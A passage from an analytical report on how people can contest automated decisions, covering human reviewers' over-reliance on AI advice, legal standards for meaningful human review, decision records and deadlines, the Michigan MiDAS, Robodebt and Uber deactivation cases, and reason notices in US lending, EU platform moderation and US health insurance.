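| Employment algorithm and wristband, 24 people | Confidence in a vote | Yes, through interviews | No | No |
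| Explanations of two loan refusals, legal experts | Partly | The experts' own ratings | No | Only their opinion of what would help |
| Holiday-letting letter, 21 people | Discussed | Discussed | No | Imagined only |
| Land and housing, 44 people | Discussed | Discussed | One example | Yes, in accounts of real appeals |

The only study that covers challenges that succeeded in real cases did not involve AI and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much an explanation of an automated decision raises a person's chances of success.

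### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

The applicant's other protection is the officer who checks her file. *Over-reliance* means following a system's wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its correct advice.

Suppose a system decides 90 of 100 loan files correctly and an officer working alone would get 80 right. An officer who confirms every output gets 90 right, which looks like an improvement, but corrects none of the system's ten errors. A study that reports only average accuracy can therefore make a useless check look successful. For an applicant whose file is one of the ten, the important figure is how often the officer overrules the system when it is wrong.

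*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians were asked why patients could not breathe properly. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Good advice from an AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Wrong advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation, but the difference between these two drops could be due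 to chance. The explanations were chest X-rays that highlighted the areas that had influenced the model. In the biased models these areas could be irrelevant to the illness, but this rarely made the clinicians suspicious of the advice.

Professionals who make hiring and lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 of them in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's research centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system. A credit officer may have similar priorities, since her manager is more likely to notice a loan that defaults than a good customer she turned away.

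### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations help in some experiments, usually when they make checking the AI's advice easier than solving the problem from scratch. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if the person can use it to verify the answer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Finding the exit of a difficult maze takes effort, but anybody can see whether a highlighted route runs through a wall. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the advice easy to check in this way, and also when they earned more for a correct answer. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

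A SHAP chart doesn't show a credit officer whether the data behind a decision is correct. It might show that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 40 points, but not whether the missed payment was hers. If the screen put the date of birth in the register beside the one on her identity card, the officer could spot a mismatch in seconds. The officer needs this comparison more than a better explanation of the formula.

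Making people think before they see the AI's answer also helps. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some of their 199 participants make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who immediately got a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited most. A lender that chooses the review screen its officers prefer might therefore choose the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes.

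Mazes and quizzes are simpler than loan files, and participants know that a right answer exists. The experiments support giving reviewers the source documents, but they cannot show how many wrongful refusals a particular lender would catch.

### When required oversight protects the system

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a human to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do the overseeing the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies still make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm, because an agency can point to the human as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

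Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan. Under a similar rule, the lender in the loan example could not cite its officers as a safeguard until it had tested how many wrong refusals they catch. It could test this by mixing files with planted errors into their ordinary work.

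His criticism is strongest where the reviewer has only the information the system had. The clinicians and the lending professionals were in that position, and so was the officer who first confirmed the decision to refuse the applicant. An officer who handles her objection also has her identity papers and her written statement that the payment is not hers. This officer only has to compare two dates of birth, not predict repayment better than the formula. The evidence against human sign-off therefore counts less against review after a challenge, provided that the second officer looks at the new information.

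### What makes human involvement real in law

Whether an officer really checks a decision also determines which rights the applicant has, because the GDPR's right to contest covers only solely automated decisions. If an officer's click counted as human involvement, the applicant would lose that right even though the officer gave her no practical protection. She also cannot see what the officer did.

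European regulators tried to prevent this in their joint guidelines on the GDPR, which state that an organisation cannot avoid the rules by fabricating human involvement. The check must be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch court applied the same idea in the Uber case. The SCHUFA ruling gives a further argument that the rules apply when a lender draws strongly on someone else's score. British law now requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

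*Authority* is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper. A job description may allow an officer to approve a refused loan, but her manager may expect her to justify every approval in writing, and no refusals. *Information* is missing if her screen shows 280 and "refuse" but not the register entry. *Time* per file can be calculated. An officer who signs 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, including opening it.

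*Willingness to depart* from the output is harder to establish. If officers have confirmed all of the last 5,000 refusals, either the system made no mistakes or the officers were not looking for any. The planted errors would help to show which is true. A high rate of departures doesn't prove good review either, because officers might be overruling correct decisions out of prejudice.

A nominal signature would not take away any of the applicant's rights under the AI Act or the Consumer Credit Directive, because both also cover decisions that a human signs. Such a signature matters more where neither law applies and a person has to rely on the GDPR, for example when a letting agency's software rejects a tenant using rules that its staff wrote.

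### What the reviewer should write down

A file note reading "Reviewed, decision confirmed" cannot be challenged, because it gives an appeal body nothing to examine. Suppose that the second officer maintains the refusal. An adequate note might read as follows:

> The applicant denies that the missed payment is hers. I opened the register entry and her identity card. The names match, but I did not compare the dates of birth. I had seen the score of 280 before I read her letter. I could have approved the loan without asking anyone. I maintain the refusal because the register is normally reliable.

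The officer reviewed the case badly, but his note is a good record of what he did. The applicant or an ombudsman can see at once that he skipped the comparison that would have settled the matter. They can also see that he answered the applicant's objection with a general statement about the register, which would not meet the courts' tests for adequate reasons.

The note contains what an outsider needs to test the review: the objection, the documents the officer opened, what he did not check, whether he knew the system's answer beforehand, his power to change it and his reason. If he reran the formula, he should add the inputs and the result. He should write the note when he decides, since a court may disregard reasons that first appear during a dispute. The lender's software can record when he opened each document, so nobody has to rely on his memory.

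Such notes take time, and officers may start copying standard phrases. A lender could ask for a short note at first sign-off and a full one only if somebody objects. Even the short note should list the documents the officer opened, or the applicant will have no evidence if the officer signed without properly reviewing the case.

### Whether explanations pacify

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that explanations given under the GDPR's right to an explanation, as the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in the Dun & Bradstreet case, may calm people without helping them. The company that made the decision also selects and writes the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding responsibility. Outsiders have little to check its account against, because the company does not have to disclose the formula and can delay by claiming trade secrecy.

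Metikoš concludes that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes too far as a reading of the ruling, which requires the principles "actually applied". He has a point in practice, though, because someone who receives a false but plausible letter doesn't know to ask for a better one.

Experiments support the worry that explanations can calm people without helping them challenge a decision. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) found that users given explanations with no real content trusted the system about as much as those given real ones. One legal expert in State and colleagues' study thought the DiCE explanation would be great for making a customer happy, but could not see how it would help the customer assess whether the bank had discriminated against her.

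Being heard has value even when it cannot change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Some participants could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others could comment only afterwards, when their comments could change nothing, and the rest could not comment at all. Those who commented afterwards considered the procedure fairer than those who could not comment, but less fair than those who commented beforehand. People care whether an institution treats them as worth listening to, and a refused applicant can reasonably want to be heard even if the refusal was correct.

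Metikoš accepts that people value procedures in this way, but argues that an institution can exploit this. The same experiment shows both that a hearing can matter to people who cannot change the result and that a decision-maker can gain approval by listening after it has made up its mind.

Whether an explanation only placates the applicant depends on what she can do with it. A sympathetic phone call about how carefully the bank assesses risk might satisfy her but leave the debt of someone with the same name on her file. If the officer also read out the four inputs and could correct them, the call could get her the loan. People are also not always easy to placate. Those who read about Kim's refusal still thought she had no real voice, even when she could appeal.

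Metikoš would keep the right to an explanation but strengthen it. He hopes that courts will read the AI Act's version as requiring models that people can interpret directly, with as much access as possible for critical outsiders. A journalist or a consumer group could then find errors for people who never suspect that their letter is wrong.

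## When the explanation arrives and what must be kept

A letter that names the missed payment will not help the loan applicant much if it arrives after the flat she wanted has been sold. By then the lender may also have changed its formula, so the letter may not give the true reason. The lender can give an explanation before the decision, with it, on request afterwards, or during an appeal.

### Four moments

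Before it decides, the lender cannot give reasons, but it can show the applicant the four inputs it is about to rely on and ask whether they are correct. She points to the missed payment and an officer checks it, which prevents a wrongful refusal that she would otherwise have to contest. This step adds a message and a few days' delay to every application, including the many that contain no mistake.

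When a lender sends reasons with a refusal, they also reach applicants who would never have thought to ask, and the applicant can object the same day. But the lender then has to produce reasons for thousands of refusals that nobody will dispute. This takes little work with a points formula and much more with a language model, because the model's explanations need testing.

Explaining decisions only on request saves work if few people ask. But an officer then has to reconstruct an old decision, and the applicant has to know she can ask. If the deadline for objecting is short, it may pass while she waits for the explanation.

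An appeal can reveal the most about a decision, because a court can order the lender to hand over documents. But the applicant has to appeal without knowing whether she has a case, and each appeal costs the lender far more than a letter. By then the lender also has a position to defend, which is partly why courts distrust reasons first given in litigation.

### Deadlines for reasons and for challenges

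| Law | When the explanation is due | Time to challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, request under Article 15 | Within one month of the request, or three if it is complex | The GDPR sets no limit for contesting; national limits apply in court |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Notice of a refusal without undue delay; no fixed number of days for the explanation | Left to national law |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Notice within 30 days of a complete application; if it only offers reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to answer | Five years to sue |
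| EU Digital Services Act, for online platforms | No later than the start of the restriction | At least six months for a complaint to the platform |
| EU Platform Work Directive (national laws were due by 2 December 2026) | No later than the day a suspension takes effect | No fixed limit; the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No deadline | No deadline |

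Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but sets no deadline for the deployer to provide it. The Digital Services Act is more helpful, because the six months for complaining start only on the day the platform informs the user of its decision.

The answer to a GDPR request can easily arrive after the deadline for challenging the decision. People generally have one month to object to an official decision in Germany and six weeks in the Netherlands. A German claimant who asks for an explanation on the fifth day may still be waiting when the month ends. German law does not require an objection to include reasons, so she should object at once and argue her case later. If the official notice does not mention the right to object, she has a year instead of a month.

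### Notices that people never saw

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared what employers and benefit claimants had reported, decided whether claimants had committed fraud, and collected money from those it found had. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020).

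According to the court, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, and the claimant had 14 days to answer on paper or 10 days online. If she did not answer, the system recorded that she had deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. She then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded the money and intercepted her tax refunds. If this did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

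Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 a questionnaire appeared in her online account, with ten days to answer. She was no longer claiming and had little reason to check the account. A year later MiDAS found that she had committed fraud and billed her for 7,095 dollars in benefits and a penalty of 28,380 dollars, four times as much. The agency did not warn her on the form that silence would count as fraud, although a consulting firm had advised it to make clear that a reply was required.

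The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought that person had caused the overpayment on purpose. They also did not mention that people with a good excuse could appeal late. Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal.

Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But few people appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 cases that ended through appeals and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. When staff reviewed the unappealed cases, they reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. About 44,000 wrong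 findings would have stood if the state had waited for people to object.

The better-known 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In most of the final review's reversals, the agency had overpaid the claimant but the claimant had not intended fraud, so some people still owed money after a reversal. The penalty depended on intent, the one point on which the notices gave no reasons.

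In 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that it must give people a chance to rebut an allegation before finding fraud. The district court recorded this in a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), and also found that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people what the agency suspected.

A federal appeals court was less critical. In the 2023 ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, it held that two supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims. The agency had sent each plaintiff notices and had taken no money until months or years later. The court did not decide whether the notices satisfied the Constitution.

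Under this reasoning, a notice is timely once the agency has sent it. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an address she had left, and the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages while some of its letters were being returned as undeliverable. She accepted that she should have updated her address and that she had misreported her pay by mistake. An agency cannot make people read their mail, but it can notice when a letter is returned, and it does not have to treat the lack of a reply as an admission.

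### People asked to disprove a calculation

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government wrote to people before demanding payment, but expected them to prove its calculation wrong. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the government averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits.

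Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, declaring everything correctly. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming.

Australia's Robodebt letters told people to disprove an alleged discrepancy or pay. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to obtain them itself. The letters did not explain why or how the debt had arisen, and during some periods they gave no telephone number. Some of the alleged debts dated from 2010–11, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into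 the Robodebt Scheme. Many people had probably thrown the evidence away by the time the letters arrived.

Adding the sentence "We divided your annual income by 26" would have let anyone who had worked for only part of the year see the mistake without a payslip.

*Accountability and justice*, an Australian report that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

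Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had also relied on averaged wages in 72% of one batch of 6,872 fraud findings that were later reversed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

### Drivers who lost their accounts at once

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers automatically and telling them too little about it. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for instance when it registered a detour that seemed to inflate the fare. Suspended drivers immediately lost their income from Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), from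 the French regulator CNIL, says that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all.

Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling on it. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The authority found that Uber did automate some permanent deactivations, for drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the fraud suspensions, for which the authority had published no total by August, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

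The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, so the drivers waited six years for this decision, and they get none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A suspended driver needed a same-day message naming the trip, so that he could reply that the road had been closed.

### Why a late explanation may be a false one

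Delay can make an explanation unfaithful even if the lender is honest. Suppose the lender refuses the loan in March and retrains its formula in May, after which a missed payment lowers the score by 25 points instead of 40. The applicant asks for the reasons in June.

If an officer puts the applicant's March file through the June formula, he gets 295. This is still a refusal, so nothing looks wrong, but the letter will tell her that she was 5 points short when she was actually 20 points short. If he uses her June file, which shows 13 months at her address, the score is 301 and he cannot reproduce the refusal. If the register has since corrected its entry, he will find no missed payment and may conclude that she has nothing to complain about.

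Language models make this harder because their answers vary between runs. Switching off the random choice of words reduces this variation but may not remove it, because small rounding differences can depend on what else the provider's computers are processing. The lender therefore needs to keep the original output and access to the same version of the model.

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), by Piernot and Ana Jankov, explains that companies often record only the data they send to an AI service and the result they get back. Their logs leave out the model version, the instructions and documents it used, and the cutoffs applied. Providers also update or replace the models they host. As a result, a company that has to explain a decision may lack the evidence to do so.

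### The decision record

A *decision record* is the stored inputs, model version, output, human actions and reasons for one decision. The lender has to save this record when it makes the decision, because it cannot reliably rebuild it later.

| What the record must hold | In the loan example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs as the model received them, with source and date | One missed payment, retrieved from the register on 3 March | The lender; the register has the original entry |
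| The exact model version and settings | The March formula and the cutoff of 300; for a language model, also the prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and sampling settings | The provider has the model; the lender often has the prompt and the cutoff |
| The output and any later processing | 280, converted to "refuse" | The lender |
| Human actions, with times | An officer opened the file at 10:02 and confirmed at 10:03 | The lender |
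| Reasons and notices, with evidence of delivery | The refusal letter of 4 March, and whether it came back | The lender |
| Objections, corrections and reruns | Entry removed, new score 320 | The lender and the register |

The times matter because people may remember a review that never happened. A Michigan official who had examined Mendyk's file said that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the file showed "batch", the system's label for an automatic step, beside each change of status. The changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

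Evidence that a notice was delivered can prevent years of argument. Lillian Scott's challenge to another Michigan fraud finding reached a circuit court in 2018. In May 2023 it was back before the Michigan Court of Appeals, where the dispute included whether she had received notice (*Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2023).

When several firms are involved, each may have only part of the evidence. For MiDAS, the agency supplied the rules, FAST Enterprises turned them into software, and CSG Government Solutions gave advice and managed the project. Both companies denied responsibility for the harm. The judge had to work through contracts and testimony to establish what each had done, a task no claimant could have completed in 30 days.

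The lender, as the deployer, should be responsible for producing the whole record, because it is the only firm the applicant deals with. If it cannot store part of the record itself, such as the provider's model, its contract should require the provider to keep each version working and rerun files on request. The provider would not have to reveal its weights. Before withdrawing a version, the provider should warn the lender so that it can have every file still in dispute rerun.

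The record has to last as long as a challenge is possible, and current rules do not ensure this. The AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, and this duty has been postponed to December 2027. American lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, although an applicant has five years to sue. If a lender keeps complete files for years, a theft exposes more people. The lender can reduce this risk by restricting access to old records and deleting them once the time for challenges has passed, unless a dispute is still open.

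### Suspending the decision during a challenge

An objection made in time may not help if the deployer carries out the decision anyway. Grant Bauserman received MiDAS notices in December 2014 demanding 19,910 dollars, and protested within the deadline. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants like him could sue the state for damages.

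Timing was also an issue in that lawsuit, because the state argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2017). The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that the six-month deadline for suing ran from when a plaintiff first lost property, so Bauserman and one other plaintiff had sued in time, but a third had not. About 3,000 people eventually shared a $20 million settlement, which was approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

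By then the agency had agreed to hold off collecting during an appeal and to send fraud findings by post as well as email, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). German administrative law goes further, since an objection generally suspends an official decision automatically, with exceptions for urgent cases and public charges.

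The drawbacks of suspending a decision depend on what the decision does. An agency that pauses debt collection can still collect the debt later, with interest, so the case for pausing is strong. Continuing to pay a disputed benefit is riskier because the money may be gone if the claimant loses. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that risk for welfare in *Goldberg*. Suspending the loan refusal would achieve nothing because the applicant still would not have the money. The lender could instead keep its interest rate available and review her objection before the seller's deadline.

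### When speed matters more than detail

A bank that sees a thief emptying a customer's account has to block the payments before hearing from the customer, and a detailed explanation might show the thief how to avoid the next block. Money-laundering law may also forbid the bank to reveal that it has reported a suspicion. In such cases the bank can reasonably act first and explain in full later.

The customer still needs a short message at once. It could say that the bank has blocked a transfer of 900 euros made at 14:10, that she can confirm or deny the transfer by telephone, and that an employee will look at the case by the next morning. This is enough for her to correct a mistake, and it reveals little about how the bank detects fraud. The software should save the full record when it blocks the transfer, and the block should end automatically if nobody confirms the block in time.

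A deployer should not get this latitude merely because it uses the word "fraud". MiDAS and Robodebt were used to reclaim money that people had received months or years before, so a few weeks' delay would have done the state little harm. A sudden suspension may be justified if a driver appears to be stealing from passengers that evening. But low ratings accumulate over many trips, so a platform has time to show them to the driver and hear his answer before it closes the account.

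## What happened where reasons are already required for every decision

American lenders, European online platforms and American health insurers already have to give people reasons for individual decisions, and they give enormous numbers of them. Software writes most of these reasons. Published statistics show how often people challenge platforms' and insurers' decisions, but not whether the wording of a notice made any difference.

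### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she fell short of the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

Scoring software usually picks the reasons a lender gives. It ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each compared with other people. Each factor has a *reason code* that stands for a fixed phrase, and the lender prints the phrases for the top few codes. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the law sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant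 cannot see why "age of automobile" matters. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

A sample form in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons and has a line for others. If the true reason is not listed, the lender must not tick the nearest one. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead.

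An American notice could work fairly well for the loan applicant. Compared with an average applicant, she lost points on all four inputs to the formula, so a notice with four reasons would cover all of them, including "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". She knows she has never missed a payment, so she could tell that this reason was wrong. The notice would also have to name the credit agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any mistakes. But if the lender used several hundred inputs, the false entry might rank fifth and be left out of the notice.

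She would also have to deal with two companies, because the lender knows why it refused her but the agency has the record that needs correcting. The sample letter tells her that the agency cannot explain the refusal. Regulation B does not require the lender to reconsider after the agency corrects the record, so she might have to apply again.

Some applicants receive two lists of factors, one explaining their credit score and one explaining the lender's decision. A lender that used a credit agency's score must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. The CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. If the lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. An applicant who passed the scoring stage but failed the officer's assessment should therefore be told what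 the officer objected to.

The bureau published two circulars about more complicated models. The 2022 circular affirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe these notices. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which Venable's *CFPB Weighs in on Credit Denials by Lenders When Using AI* (2023) describes as building on the first, stated that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample reasons if these did not specifically and accurately identify the actual reasons. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023), the lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein objected that the bureau had departed from the law and created uncertainty. Their objection had some basis, since the official interpretation accepts reasons as short as "length of residence".

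The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general grounds, such as reducing the burden on companies, and does not discuss what either circular said about reasons. The bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The rule against ticking the nearest box is in Appendix C, so it still applies to a lender that uses AI. But the bureau also announced that it would cut back enforcement to what the law strictly requires, which makes giving vague reasons less risky for the lender.

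Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a rule that looked neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. The test dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). An applicant may still learn from her notice that "length of residence" counted against her, but if she suspects that this factor excludes far more people from one ethnic group, she can no longer challenge it under the regulation on that ground.

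Nobody seems to have measured how often these notices help people find mistakes in their credit files. Lenders do not have to publish how many refused applicants order the free report, dispute an entry and then get a loan. After decades of notices, it is still unclear whether they help many people correct their files or only a persistent few.

### Restrictions on European platforms

When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover:

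- the restriction, including where it applies and for how long
- the facts the platform relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can seek redress.

*Record Sufficiency* calls this statement the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. The loan applicant's lender would have to provide much more than it does now if it had to fill one in.

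Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. It held 2.8 billion records by January 2024, four months after its launch. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million of them from ten days in November 2023. The field for the facts of the case allows 5,000 characters, but most platforms filled it with a standard text. Google Shopping used the same general paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote little more than that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used only two different entries between them, which stated that the content or the account violated the terms of use.

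AliExpress did better, telling one seller that a particular product's brand name was wrong and another that a product looked too much like a certain logo. This shows that a platform handling many cases can identify the fault in each one, at least for product listings.

The law is vague about how much detail a statement needs. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that no benchmark exists for this. They also blame the database's design. Platforms have to choose one of 17 categories for each decision, and the catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories, such as nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with more specific categories, so a platform can pick the vague category without saying anything false.

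Ranucci and colleagues support this with Kaushal and colleagues' finding that 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms. They treat that figure as the share of statements that used the catch-all category, but a statement can cite the terms and still be specific. For example, Google Shopping gave the ground "promotional overlay on image" in 37% of its statements about breaches of its terms, so a seller knows exactly what to remove from the picture.

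More recent data raise doubts about the statements' accuracy as well as their detail. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025 with the same platforms' summary reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in the summaries but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it often acted almost instantly. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contained 170,000. Users therefore cannot rely on the statements' automation field to learn whether a person looked at their posts.

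The database doesn't fully show what users were told or when. It leaves out the moderated content, so a phrase that looks empty there may have appeared next to the offending post when the user saw it. Trujillo and colleagues also found that X took a median of 30.9 days to submit its statements to the database, but X may have notified users much sooner.

Users who disagree can complain to the platform for free under Article 20, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Under Article 21, they can also take the dispute to a certified outside body (European Commission, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*). In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*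 (2026). No other system of individual reasons has recorded nearly as many successful challenges. They still concern a small minority of restrictions, since eight platforms alone reported 630 million restrictions in six months.

Very few people took their disputes to the outside bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Platforms rejected about 115 million internal appeals over the two years. The outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in that half-year. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains that platforms have made this route "Europe's best-kept-secret", although statements of reasons are supposed to mention it. It has an interest in receiving more cases, but the small number of disputes supports its complaint. Its rulings do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage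 with it in good faith. Courthouse News reports that campaign groups submitted large batches of complaints about racist content that platforms had left online, so the disputes are not a cross-section of people who lost a post or an account.

### Health insurance claims in the United States

When an American health insurer denies a claim, federal rules require it to give the specific reason, the denial code and its meaning, any standard it applied, and instructions for appealing. If the insurer considers the treatment medically unnecessary, the patient can also get the clinical reasoning free of charge. The codes come from the insurer's claims software, much as a lender's reasons come from its scoring software.

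The best public figures cover plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed them in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19%, and the rate ranged from 3% to 36% between insurers. Patients appealed 262,982 of these denials, or about 3 in 1,000. Insurers upheld the denial in 165,863 of the appeals, which is 63% (KFF gives 66%). Slightly more than a third of the appeals succeeded.

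At least 5,881 cases went on to an independent reviewer. Nobody can calculate how many of those patients won, because the government withholds small counts. Many patients do not know they have this option. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

Insurers tell the government little about why they deny claims. In their reports, 36% of the reasons are listed as "other" and 25% as administrative problems, while only 5% concern medical necessity. The letters patients receive may be more specific. But regulators cannot use the reported reasons to find out which kinds of denial tend to be wrong, because the data do not connect the reasons to the treatments.

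A clinic can also correct a denial without an appeal. If it misspelled a patient's name, for example, it can fix the mistake and send the claim again. If the insurer then pays, the claim does not count as denied. Such corrections may be more common than successful appeals, and they depend on somebody at the clinic understanding the denial code.

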